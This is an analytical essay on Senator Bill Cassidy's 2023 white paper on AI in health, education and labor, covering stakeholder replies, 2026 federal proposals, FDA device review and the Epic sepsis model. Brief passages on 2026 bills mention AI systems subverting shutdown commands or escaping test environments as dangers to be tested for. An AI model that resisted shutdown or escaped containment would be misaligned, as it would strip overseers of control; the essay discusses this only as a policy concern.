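# Bill Cassidy's 2023 White Paper on Congress and AI in Health, Education and Labor

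## What the white paper is and how it asked for comments

On 6 September 2023 Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator from Louisiana and a physician, published *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI*, a policy discussion paper about artificial intelligence in health care, education and work. Cassidy was then the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee). He argues that the laws and agencies already responsible for each field should govern AI there, and that Congress should change the law only where they are inadequate. The white paper has no legal force. Much of it is description and questions, and at the end Cassidy invites readers to email their answers.

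### The committee and the ranking member

The Senate does most of its detailed work on legislation in committees, each responsible for its own areas of law. HELP covers the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices; the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research; and the Departments of Education and Labor. It also covers two smaller agencies that are important to the workplace part of the paper: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination, and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes over workers' rights to organize. HELP drafts laws that these agencies apply, and it questions their officials.

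HELP's jurisdiction over health, education and labor explains why one paper deals with X-ray software, homework and hiring tests, but it doesn't cover everything Cassidy discusses. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, belongs mainly to the Senate Finance Committee, so HELP could not rewrite the rules for Medicare insurers' algorithms on its own. Self-driving trucks, which get a long paragraph in the section on jobs, fall under the Commerce Committee.

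A committee's chair comes from the majority party and decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it votes on. In 2023 HELP's chair was Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats. The ranking member has staff, can invite some of the witnesses, and leads the questioning for the minority. He also has bargaining power, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster and so need votes from both parties. He can introduce a bill, as any senator can, but he cannot make the committee take it up. At a HELP subcommittee hearing on medical AI, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale, Policy Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, the chair called the session to order and then thanked Ranking Member Marshall for his partnership.

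A white paper from a ranking member needs no committee vote, and no agency, company or court has to follow it. The email address for comments begins with "HELPGOP", which suggests the paper was a project of the committee's Republicans rather than the whole committee.

### September 2023

Other senators also wanted to set the terms of the debate on AI. The American Academy of Audiology told its members that Cassidy's paper came days after Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had announced a series of bipartisan forums on AI. Schumer meant the forums to cover every sector and lay a basis for later legislation. Two members of the Judiciary Committee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had their own legislative framework. *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), an October survey by the law firm Covington, describes a Congress with no emerging consensus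 on a comprehensive law but more than a dozen bipartisan bills on narrower subjects, including election deepfakes, national security and the effects of AI on workers.

Forums across all sectors put the leadership at the center of AI policy, while regulation by field would leave more of the work with committees such as HELP. This practical effect is clear, though Cassidy does not mention it. His stated reasons for regulating by field are about innovation and risk.

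### The document

The main text is 16 pages long. Three pages of "Questions for Consideration" follow, and two of those pages are numbered 17. They list 79 bullets, several of which contain more than one question.

| Field | Pages of text | Footnotes | Bulleted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2–7 | 32 | 16 |
| Education | 7–9 | 12 | 33 |
| Labor | 9–15 | 69 | 30 |

The introduction has three more footnotes, which makes 116 in all.

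Cassidy defines AI before discussing health, education and labor. He acknowledges that experts have no settled definition and offers a working one, "computers, or computer-powered machines, exhibiting human-like intelligent capabilities". According to a footnote, he drew it from two Oxford dictionary entries and a sentence by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Cassidy calls AI an umbrella term for several technologies and adds that its risks depend on how people use it.

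This definition is probably good enough for a discussion paper, but it would cause trouble in a statute because it doesn't specify how human-like a capability must be. Cassidy's own examples include software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis and programs that help employers arrange shifts, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether those count as AI. The vagueness matters less under Cassidy's approach than it would under a single AI law, because existing law covers a medical device or a hiring test whether or not anyone calls it AI.

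Cassidy treats the three fields very unevenly. On health, he judges particular bodies of law. He thinks the FDA's framework for investigating new drugs can generally adapt to AI, but says its framework for medical devices was not designed for products that keep changing. He is more cautious on labor, though those pages are longer and have more than twice as many footnotes. He goes through the main federal laws against job discrimination and reports that debate over whether they give enough protection is only beginning. The education pages name no federal law, and FERPA, which protects student records, appears only in the questions.

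Education, the field with the thinnest evidence, therefore has the most questions. This is partly because two questions about the federal and state roles in "the workforce and the workplace" are listed under education. Moving them to labor would leave education with 31 questions and labor with 32, but education would still have about twice as many questions as health and a third as many footnotes.

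The questions also vary in kind. Some are about legislation, such as what updates to the device framework Congress should consider. Others are about facts a legislator would want first, such as how schools already use AI, why employers buy it, and how fast it displaces jobs. A few concern values, including one about standards to ensure that AI respects human life "from conception to natural death". The list doesn't look much like a draft legislative program, since the word "Congress" appears in only four of the 79 bullets, three on the FDA's work and one on job losses.

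The footnotes cite roughly thirty newspaper, magazine and trade publication pieces, the largest group, and about two dozen US government documents, many from the FDA and the EEOC. They cite fewer academic articles and working papers, and only one court decision, a 1996 ruling by a federal court in Pennsylvania on an employee's emails. Many of the forecasts come from consultancies, banks and think tanks. Some of the claimed benefits are sourced to the companies selling the products. The claim about instant approval of insurance claims cites a Google Cloud press release, and the claim about an AI tutor's abilities cites the web page of its maker, Khan Academy. These claims may still be right, but they deserve less weight than the peer-reviewed studies cited elsewhere in the footnotes.

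The paper also shows signs of haste. It cites Georgia State University's graduation figures with an "Ibid." that refers to a Wall Street Journal story about a robot security guard. Another mistaken "Ibid." attributes an EEOC commissioner's view of workplace AI to a Goldman Sachs forecast.

### The request for comments

Cassidy asked for feedback on ways to improve the framework in which people develop, review and use AI. The deadline was Friday 22 September, 16 days after publication. According to the announcement, which beSpacific's *Exploring Congress' Framework for The Future of AI* quotes at length, he hoped to learn about the effects of AI and how legislation and regulation might affect its creation and use. A notice for dentists, AGD's *Senator Cassidy Releases White Paper and Request for Information On AI* (2023), gives the same purpose, and neither mentions a planned bill.

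Cassidy gave an email address and a deadline for comments. He set no format, mentioned no public docket (an official file where anyone can read what others have sent), and did not promise to publish the replies or a summary of them. A federal agency proposing a regulation must generally take public comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final version, but a senator gathering ideas has no such duty. A reply may therefore have left no public record unless its sender posted it. The white paper also does not explain how Cassidy's staff meant to weigh a hospital lobby's letter against a teacher's.

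Cassidy issued a second request for comments the same week, on health data privacy. Crowell & Moring's *Senate HELP Committee Ranking Member Requests Stakeholder Feedback on AI* (2023), a law firm's alert to clients, treats the two requests as separate and remarks on the short time allowed for responding to each. They are easy to confuse because the white paper also discusses patient privacy, and one of its questions is whether HIPAA, the main federal law on medical records, can protect patients when clinicians use AI. A letter to Cassidy about health data from that September could therefore be a response to either request.

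### Who replied, and how outsiders read the paper

Several organizations posted their comments or notices of them. Hospitals replied through two national associations. The Federation of American Hospitals (2023) sent a letter, and the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organizations, replied in *AHA RFI Response to Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* (2023). HIMSS (2023), a society for health information technology, and the telehealth group ATA Action (2023) also commented. The American College of Radiology, whose specialty already uses a good deal of AI, announced its reply in *ACR Provides Input to Senate HELP Committee on AI Oversight*. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) commented as a legal advocate for patients.

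Outside health care, the software industry's trade association, SIIA (2023), which has more than 450 member companies, sent comments. Jester, Boroughs and Davidson (2023), in *Response to the White Paper*, replied for the Association of American Universities and offered to bring campus AI experts together for the senator. The policy research organization Mathematica also sent comments. Seven of these nine replies are dated the day of the deadline.

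Six of the nine groups whose comments are easy to find work in health care, the field in which Cassidy asked the fewest questions. None represents employees or schoolteachers. Unions and teachers may have sent letters without posting them, since groups without a government-affairs office are less likely to post theirs.

Press coverage also leaned toward health care. CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, published *Key Takeaways from Sen. Cassidy's White Paper on AI* (2023) the day the white paper was released. The American Action Forum's *AI in Health Care*, a think tank newsletter, mentioned all three fields and then started with drug development. By October, HAP (2023), which represents Pennsylvania hospitals, was describing the white paper as a report about AI in health care, although well over half of it covers other subjects.

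Law firms covered the white paper by practice area. *Framework for the Future of AI* (Ackerman, Danzis and colleagues, 2023) focused on health and life sciences, among the fields under HELP's jurisdiction. Two days earlier, Inside Global Tech's *Senate Whitepaper Addresses AI in the Workplace* (2023) had covered hiring and management and linked to a separate post on health care. These alerts are reliable on dates and contents, but law firms wrote them to tell clients they could comment, and they are a poor guide to how much the paper mattered in the Senate.

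The audiologists' notice was unusual in addressing Cassidy's general argument. It described him as advising against a government-wide approach and favoring action by Congress only where an agency's oversight falls short. That is close to what he wrote, though he refers to legal frameworks that cannot accommodate AI rather than to agencies doing their job badly.

### Cassidy's offices since 2023

Republicans won control of the Senate in the November 2024 elections, and Cassidy became chair of HELP in January 2025. This gave him power over hearings and committee votes that he had lacked when he published the white paper.

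He will hold it for only two years. Cassidy voted in 2021 to convict Donald Trump at his second impeachment trial, and in 2026 Trump urged Louisiana Republicans to vote against him. Cassidy came third in the party primary on 16 May with about 25 percent of the vote, behind Representative Julia Letlow with 45 percent and the state treasurer, John Fleming, with 28, according to ABC News' *Trump-endorsed Louisiana Rep. Letlow defeats Fleming in competitive GOP Senate runoff* (2026). The loss ended his bid for a third term, as CBS News' *Letlow, Fleming advance to runoff in Louisiana GOP Senate primary, defeating Cassidy* (2026) reported. Letlow won the runoff in June and narrowly beat the Democrat Jamie Davis for the seat on 3 November, according to Hawkins' *Julia Letlow narrowly wins Louisiana U.S. Senate seat* (2026).

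The same elections gave the Senate back to the Democrats, according to the Associated Press story in WBRZ's *Democrats have won the US Senate* (2026), so the next chair of HELP will come from their side and the senior Republican will again be the ranking member. In October, Lim (2026) wrote in *Republican leadership of Senate health panel in doubt* that it was unclear who the senior Republican would be. Cassidy has stayed outspoken, and in mid-November he demanded that the health secretary be replaced, according to Political Wire's *Bill Cassidy Calls for RFK Jr. to Be Fired* (2026). His term ends on 3 January 2027.

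## Why the paper opposes a single AI law or regulator

On the first page of the white paper, Cassidy argues against a single AI law because AI's risks depend on its use. A program that reads X-rays can miss a tumor, and one that ranks job applicants can shut out disabled people. The remedies for those failures have little in common, so he argues that Congress should look at "the specific context" in which AI works.

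Cassidy cites software as a precedent. The United States has "no federal department of software, nor should there be", he writes, and the officials who oversee power plants, airplanes and X-ray machines also deal with the software inside them. He wants the same for AI. He says policymakers should adapt existing frameworks, and Congress should create new ones or modernize the old only if those frameworks cannot accommodate AI as it keeps changing.

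### The existing-framework test

Cassidy's last step amounts to a test of existing frameworks, though he doesn't name it and words it loosely. He lists modernizing a framework among the last resorts, alongside creating a new one, so "adapting" must mean something milder, presumably agencies issuing guidance and enforcing current statutes. Yet two pages later he suggests that Congress may need to make "targeted updates" to medical device law, so a framework can apparently fail in part.

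Cassidy never says who decides that a framework has failed, or by what measure. If Congress counted injuries, it would tend to wait until people had been hurt, whereas counting useful products stuck in review might lead it to act sooner, and perhaps to loosen the rules. An agency judging its own framework could have reasons to defend it or to ask for more power. On medical devices, Cassidy relies partly on the FDA's own acknowledgement that the law may need updating, which is the closest he comes to saying who should decide. In one of his closing questions, he asks who should determine "safe and appropriate applications" of algorithms, but that concerns products rather than laws.

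Cassidy rejects a "sweeping, one-size-fits-all approach", which he says will not work and will stifle innovation. He does not mention any proposal for a new AI agency, and the closest he comes is the line about a department of software. It is fairly safe to infer that he would oppose an AI regulator, but some common descriptions of his position go further than his text.

Cassidy wants frameworks that protect against "mission-critical risks", a term he leaves undefined. The paper never uses the phrase "risk-based", but its labor questions ask for examples of high-risk and low-risk uses, so he probably means to treat high-risk uses more strictly. However, "mission-critical" usually describes a failure that would stop an organization's work, so it may not cover a hiring program that rejects disabled applicants for years without causing its owner any trouble.

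### Would one law protect the big companies?

Cassidy's second argument is that "top-down, all-encompassing frameworks" could entrench today's leading AI companies and so limit the problems that future innovators use AI to solve. He cites no evidence for this and doesn't explain the mechanism. The usual reasoning is that a license or an audit costs a small company a larger share of its income than it costs a big one, and that a company that can easily comply may welcome a rule that keeps rivals out.

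In 2023, OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. This is consistent with Cassidy's suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a company can also want licensing because it worries about safety.

Cassidy's concern about protecting incumbents also gives only limited support to his case against a single AI law, because rules made field by field can protect incumbents too. FDA review, for example, is expensive, and established device makers know how to get through it. The concern is a reason to keep the cost of rules down, especially for small firms, whether Congress passes one law or several.

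### Is AI enough like software?

The American Hospital Association accepted Cassidy's comparison to software almost as he put it, writing that a sector-specific approach "has worked well for software applications". It also argued, as Cassidy does not, that a uniform rule might be too weak for hospitals because it could miss safety and privacy risks specific to health care.

The hospitals also raised a problem with the existing-framework test. They told Cassidy that because AI changes so often, good regulation would depend on the "mindset and methodology" of the agencies as well as on the frameworks. An agency may be too slow even when the statute it applies is adequate, and the test doesn't account for that. The hospital association still preferred to build on existing frameworks and fill some gaps in device law. Hospitals already answer to health regulators, so they had little to gain from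 another one.

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, disputed the comparison. It listed four differences:

- Programmers can read source code to find out why software misbehaves, while the developers of advanced AI often cannot explain what their systems do.
- Ordinary software has a limited set of functions, while advanced AI works across many fields.
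- Developers keep discovering abilities in their AI systems that they did not know about.
- AI systems go on learning and changing after release.

The last of these points is overstated, because most chatbots change only when the developer releases a new version, as with other software. Opacity is a real problem, but regulators have dealt with it before. The FDA approves some drugs on the evidence of trials even though nobody fully understands how they work. Hidden abilities are more troublesome, because testers can only look for effects they have thought of.

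Cassidy's comparison is weakest for general-purpose AI, because a regulator that oversees AI according to its use has to know how it will be used, and even the developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not know that.

The Institute agreed that uniform regulation could overlook differences between fields, and it wanted existing agencies to keep overseeing narrow systems such as software for assessing students. It also proposed a central body to license advanced general-purpose AI. That body would test each system before release for bias, reliability, suitability in different contexts and potential for catastrophe. It would advise the other agencies and coordinate the response to an AI emergency.

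Developers of these systems, and of systems designed for critical settings, would face strict liability, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. A user who materially altered a system could share the liability. Doctors and others with a special duty to their clients would remain responsible for deciding when to rely on AI. The Institute reasoned that the developer usually knows far more than a hospital or school about how a system works, so it should bear the cost when the system goes wrong.

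Mathematica recommended overseeing AI systems at different stages of their life, through "upstream" risk management and "downstream" audits. Independent third parties would evaluate risk assessments and test them with the people a system will serve. It also urged investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, so that developers can build safety into any future artificial general intelligence.

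Much of this would fit Cassidy's approach. The FDA could require audits of medical AI, Congress could require them for hiring software, and funding alignment research requires no regulator. Upstream risk management is harder to assign to an existing agency, because some of it happens before a system has a particular use. None of the agencies under HELP has general responsibility for how a company trains a chatbot.

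### One chatbot, a teacher and a health worker

The Institute gave an example that tests how well existing frameworks apply to AI. A teacher uses a general-purpose chatbot to personalize lesson plans, and a health worker uses the same chatbot to evaluate symptoms. Does HIPAA or FERPA cover the information the chatbot's company collects?

Whether FERPA applies when someone uses an AI tool depends on who is typing and what they type. The law binds schools that receive federal education money. If a teacher enters a student's grades, the school needs a lawful basis for sharing them with the company that runs the tool, and the Department of Education enforces that rule. FERPA does not apply if the teacher asks only for a lesson on fractions.

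HIPAA binds most health care providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its staff would normally sign a contract that puts the chatbot company under HIPAA too, and the Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the law. If a nurse instead pastes a patient's details into a personal account, the hospital may have violated HIPAA, while the company may owe the patient little beyond what its own privacy policy and state law require. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act if the company broke its promises.

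Asking whether existing frameworks can handle AI gives a usable answer on privacy. Both laws can cover the chatbot when a school or hospital controls the account, and having one product under two laws is untidy but manageable. There is a gap when someone uses a personal account. Cassidy describes a similar gap when he notes that HIPAA does not always protect health data collected through outside apps, and he says Congress should consider whether to change that. Amending privacy law would be enough, and the amendment could cover any app, with or without AI.

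The test helps much less with the quality of the chatbot's answers. If the underlying model tends to invent facts, the teacher's students can learn something false and the health worker can misjudge a symptom. The Department of Education does not approve teaching software before schools use it. The FDA's authority over a product depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a chatbot sold for general use may escape review even if nurses consult it daily. The school and the hospital can stop using the chatbot, and the hospital may have to pay an injured patient, but neither can make the company fix the model.

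Cassidy noticed part of the problem, since he asks how models "not designed with children or the classroom in mind" are used in schools. Whether this makes current frameworks "unable to accommodate" AI depends on a standard he didn't supply. The Institute would say the frameworks plainly cannot accommodate it. Cassidy could answer that malpractice law already gives hospitals a reason not to let staff diagnose patients with an unvalidated tool.

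### The best reply for Cassidy's side

Cassidy cites only one source for the claim that a sweeping approach would stifle innovation, Adam Thierer's June 2023 opinion article *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, published it. The article offers examples and reasoning but does not measure innovation. It does defend regulating AI field by field more fully than Cassidy does.

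Thierer mainly argues that agencies were already regulating AI. In February 2023 the federal road safety regulator required Tesla to recall its self-driving software and update more than 300,000 vehicles. The FDA was reviewing medical devices that use AI, and the EEOC had explained how job discrimination law applies to algorithms. Thierer counts 434 federal agencies and departments and observes that the country never had a "Federal Computer Commission". Where agencies don't regulate, people can sue over negligence or defective products. He wants all of these bodies to judge what a system does, not its data or internal design.

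The Tesla recall is good evidence that a company can be made to fix its AI without a specialist AI regulator. Thierer's focus on outcomes also addresses much of the worry about opacity. The Future of Life Institute's licensing body would have to duplicate or borrow the FDA's knowledge of medicine and a school district's knowledge of teaching to judge whether a model suits "different contexts". Even after it licensed a model, someone would still have to supervise the hospitals and schools using it.

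This reply works best for harms that show up in a particular place and that someone can put right, because a remedy such as a recall comes after the cars are on the road. Thierer concedes that Congress may need to fill gaps later, and in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he accepts some version of the precautionary principle for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Those conditions are hard to meet together, and people who want to license advanced AI mostly argue that the harm could be irreversible and catastrophic, and that waiting for it to become highly probable would be reckless.

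Although Cassidy relies on the courts, he is wary of broad liability. In 2026 he attacked Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill for "open-ended liability provisions" that would invite a wave of lawsuits, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. He would probably object to the Institute's strict liability proposal on the same grounds. But in October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

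### Cassidy on Europe and haste

Cassidy repeated his objection to a single law at a meeting of medical device manufacturers in April 2024. McCarty (2024) reported in *Cassidy sees risk of hurried US legislation for AI* that he suggested the European Union's AI Act was flawed because it spans every sector of the economy. He also said that some senators were keen to legislate without considering how little expertise Congress had, and that a hasty law might create more problems than it solved. His general counsel, Barrett Tenbarge, told another Washington audience that AI legislation "is a long-term process", according to BioWorld.

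The EU's AI Act is a single law, but it does not treat all AI the same way. It sorts many uses of AI by risk, bans a few and puts stricter duties on others. However, its history supports the Future of Life Institute on one point. The EU had to scramble to modify the act to deal with generative models, as CSIS puts it, because a chatbot did not fit neatly into rules organized by use. American agencies that regulate by use face the same difficulty.

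Cassidy's point about expertise gives Congress a reason to go slowly but little reason to prefer regulation by field, because amending the law on medical devices also takes expertise.

### The proposals of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 leading Democrats and their allies were proposing federal controls on AI models themselves. Bernie Sanders, HELP's chair in 2023, went furthest. In September he and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a cabinet-level agency that would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that companies would have to pause advanced development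 until the agency had rules in place, and would then need federal approval before deployment. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The FDA and the EEOC could not do any of this, because they can act only on a particular use of AI, such as in a medical product or a hiring decision. Sanders's department could stop a system before anyone had used it for anything.

Supporters of regulation by field object to the bill because it comes close to creating the federal department for software that Cassidy said should not exist, and because it would ban systems for their capabilities, regardless of how people used them. Its broad definition covers systems that match human cognitive performance across many tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It might include a general-purpose assistant that a hospital found useful.

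Opponents of sweeping limits also argue that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. Cassidy raised a similar concern in 2023, asking what would happen if the United States regulated AI and other countries did not. Sanders's answer is to negotiate with China, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of the time.

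Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed something closer to Cassidy's method. Under her framework of 7 October, an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would set standards for the most advanced models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. Developers would have to disclose risks and report safety incidents. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the framework had no legislative text, and her staff had not decided how to enforce it.

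Federal testers could look for dangers that don't clearly fall under health, education or labor, such as a model that helps design a biological weapon or escapes its test environment. Cantwell wants the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security, whom a hospital regulator doesn't have on staff, to lead this testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her plan would give an existing agency more to do and could let the FDA and the EEOC keep their present jobs, so it might even pass the existing-framework test. In 2023, Cassidy asked what part NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk should play in regulation.

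The best objection to Cantwell's plan is that testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even some cyber and biological capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this point about a similar plan from OpenAI. FDA reviewers can at least measure results against a specific disease and group of patients. Without agreed measures for AI, federal standards could be premature or depend too heavily on the companies they are meant to check.

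Some advocates of light regulation now see a reason for a general federal law. In later testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer complained that European rules and "excessive state and local mandates" were putting pressure on American developers. Regulation by field does little about state laws on advanced models, because no single federal agency covers those models. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Cantwell from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided it overrides state laws. In 2023, Cassidy took no position on overriding state laws.

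Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whom Thierer had praised, has already moved in that direction. Thierer built his 2023 article around Obernolte's views that Congress should regulate outcomes and avoid burdensome rules. In July 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would make rules for advanced AI and license the outside organizations that verify developers' safety work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending should spare small developers, which would address part of Cassidy's worry about incumbents. In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend a model, and states could not pass new laws on some of the same subjects, as *The FRONTIER Act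 barely creates its implementing office* explains.

Senate Democrats, who take control in January, are debating how to quickly set limits on AI, and one senator has proposed an AI select committee, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Depending on its powers, such a committee could take some work away from the HELP Committee.

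## Medicines, medical devices and patient care

Cassidy calls the FDA's framework for new drugs "generally well-suited" to AI but is doubtful about its framework for medical devices. He raises problems with insurance, privacy and liability without judging whether current law can handle them.

### New drugs

Before a company can test a new drug on people, it has to find a promising molecule, which Cassidy says can take up to 26 months. AI can help researchers predict which molecules are worth testing, or design new ones for a specific target. He notes that companies sent the FDA more than 100 drug applications with AI components in 2021.

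Cassidy doesn't explain why the framework suits AI, but it's probably because the FDA judges a drug on laboratory and trial evidence, whether a chemist or a program picked the molecule. A bad prediction mostly costs the company money. In early 2026, when Cassidy chaired the Senate HELP Committee, its paper on FDA reform, *Patients and Families First*, made a similar argument. The FDA already checks that a drug is safe enough for human trials, so further rules on AI in earlier research would probably duplicate that check.

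This reasoning is weaker when AI helps produce the evidence, for example by analyzing trial data, because an error could mislead the reviewers. The committee accepted this and asked the FDA to focus on AI whose outputs "directly inform regulatory submissions". It called its approach "risk-based" and repeated Cassidy's undefined phrase "mission-critical risks", apparently meaning serious risks that existing review would miss.

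Cassidy wanted Congress to help the FDA recruit computer scientists and biostatisticians, and to implement a 2022 agreement on industry fees that included money for reviewers. Three years later, companies were still complaining to the committee about a "reviewer lottery", and FDA teams varied in how well they knew AI. The FDA can therefore treat similar drug applications differently even if the legal framework is adequate.

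### Devices that change after review

Cassidy identifies two problems with device law. Similar programs can face very different scrutiny, depending on whether they meet the legal definition of a device, whether Congress has exempted them, and whether the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules. The FDA also reviews a product as it exists at one moment, while AI developers may want to keep improving theirs.

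Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, a use Cassidy praises. A year after FDA clearance, the company wants to retrain the software to work with a cheaper camera. A significant change like this would normally need another FDA review. With a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the retraining in its original application, along with the tests the new version must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the company can release the new version without another review, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Cassidy calls them "predetermined change protocol plans", but "control" is the usual word.

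The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments on the Proposed Framework from Ranking Member Cassidy* (2023) asked how the FDA would make sure that such changes did not reduce accuracy. The center, a think tank that takes no money from makers of the products it studies, wanted the changes to be infrequent and narrow. Its concern about accuracy is reasonable in the retina example, because the test images might include few patients like those whom clinics will photograph with the cheaper camera. The Senate HELP Committee was more enthusiastic in 2026 and reported that developers wanted the FDA to embrace the plans fully. Even a broad plan, however, covers only changes that the developer foresaw.

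The FDA had already tried a bolder idea in a pilot that began in 2017. It examined how software companies developed, tested, updated and secured their products, with the aim of certifying companies, which would then have more freedom to release software without a full review of each product. The pilot ended in 2022 with what the committee called "mixed results". The FDA explained this partly by its lack of statutory authority to make the program permanent, which left companies with little incentive to take part. The pilot is better support for changing device law than anything Cassidy says about the speed of AI, because the FDA had tried to adapt, as he wanted, and was limited by its statute.

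HIMSS, the health technology society, urged Congress to distinguish between "locked" AI, whose model stays the same, and "adaptive" AI, which learns from new data. Cassidy concentrates on products that change, but a locked model can also become less accurate if a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating different patients. A change control plan doesn't help then, because the developer hasn't changed the model, so someone has to keep checking its results.

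The American College of Radiology wanted the FDA and industry to do this checking after sale and match it to the risk. A fully autonomous system would need the most rigorous review and continuous monitoring, while a tool that assists a qualified radiologist would need less, since the radiologist can ignore it and report its mistakes. The college made an exception for software that produces measurements a radiologist can't verify on the spot. It thought some of its proposals might require wider FDA powers.

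The radiologists' distinction is sensible, but it relies heavily on the expert noticing errors. The FDA (2026) warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when they have to act quickly. The college also said its members often can't find out which patients or scanners a developer used to test a product. It proposed a public database with short labels, similar to nutrition labels, including a clear statement of whether the developer had tested the product on children.

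The National Center for Health Research thought the problems began before devices went on sale. About 99 percent of medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an older one. The center said that more than a third of FDA-cleared AI devices had won clearance through comparison with older devices that had no AI. In 2018 the agency cleared an AI program for diagnosing liver and lung cancer because it resembled imaging software from 20 years earlier.

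This is a good reason to tighten the comparison. The center's figures on recalls are less persuasive. It cites a recall rate of about 10 percent among 755 AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, but elsewhere in its letter it puts the total since 1995 at just over 500. The center also cites a study that found similar recall rates for devices in general, which suggests a weakness in device review rather than a problem specific to AI.

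In 2023 Cassidy wrote that Congress "may need to consider" updating device law. The 2026 paper goes further and recommends that Congress look for ways to "change or supplement" the review pathways for software. It adds that the FDA's action plan for AI is outdated because it does not yet address generative AI, which can give different answers to the same input. The committee did not specify what a new pathway should require.

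### The sepsis model

Cassidy's main example of medical AI going wrong is Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic is a leading supplier of electronic health records. He writes that the program "only accurately predicted the occurrence of sepsis seven percent of the time". His footnote cites *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), a commentary on research at the University of Michigan, rather than the research itself.

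The Michigan researchers tested the model on 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 33 percent of the sepsis cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. When it raised an alert, the patient had sepsis about 12 percent of the time.

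The seven percent measures something else, the model's added value over the hospital's doctors and nurses:

| Outcome for the 2,552 sepsis cases | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave no alert | 1,709 | 67% |
| The model gave an alert, and the patient received antibiotics in time anyway | 660 | 26% |
| The model gave an alert, and the patient did not receive antibiotics in time | 183 | 7% |

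An alert could have helped staff treat a patient sooner only in the last group. Cassidy's sentence is therefore wrong and makes the model look less accurate than it was. His broader point still holds, because the model missed most cases and set off alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that their threshold suited a team that wanted to flag a broad range of patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would do so, but it would not have caught any of the missed cases. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes,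 which he considered imprecise.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, and it outperformed the original at all four. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. That threshold was 14 at one system and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100.

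The spread in thresholds is a problem for any regulator that hopes to settle a product's accuracy in one review. It supports Habib and colleagues' advice that hospitals need staff who can test these models on their own patients. The new version shows that a developer can improve a product after public criticism. But according to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025, so publishing bad results evidently did not get everyone to switch. The case also raises doubts about certifying companies, since Epic was an established developer.

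### Does the FDA have authority over decision software?

Cassidy writes that the FDA responded to the sepsis findings in September 2022 by proposing guidance that would require such algorithms to be reviewed as medical devices. In fact, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) was final guidance. It followed a draft from September 2019, almost two years before the Michigan research appeared, so the sepsis findings did not start the process. The final version did go further than the draft on predictive tools. According to MedTech Dive, it brought some tools whose status had been unclear under device regulation, such as software that detects sepsis or stroke and sounds an alarm. The sepsis findings may have influenced that change.

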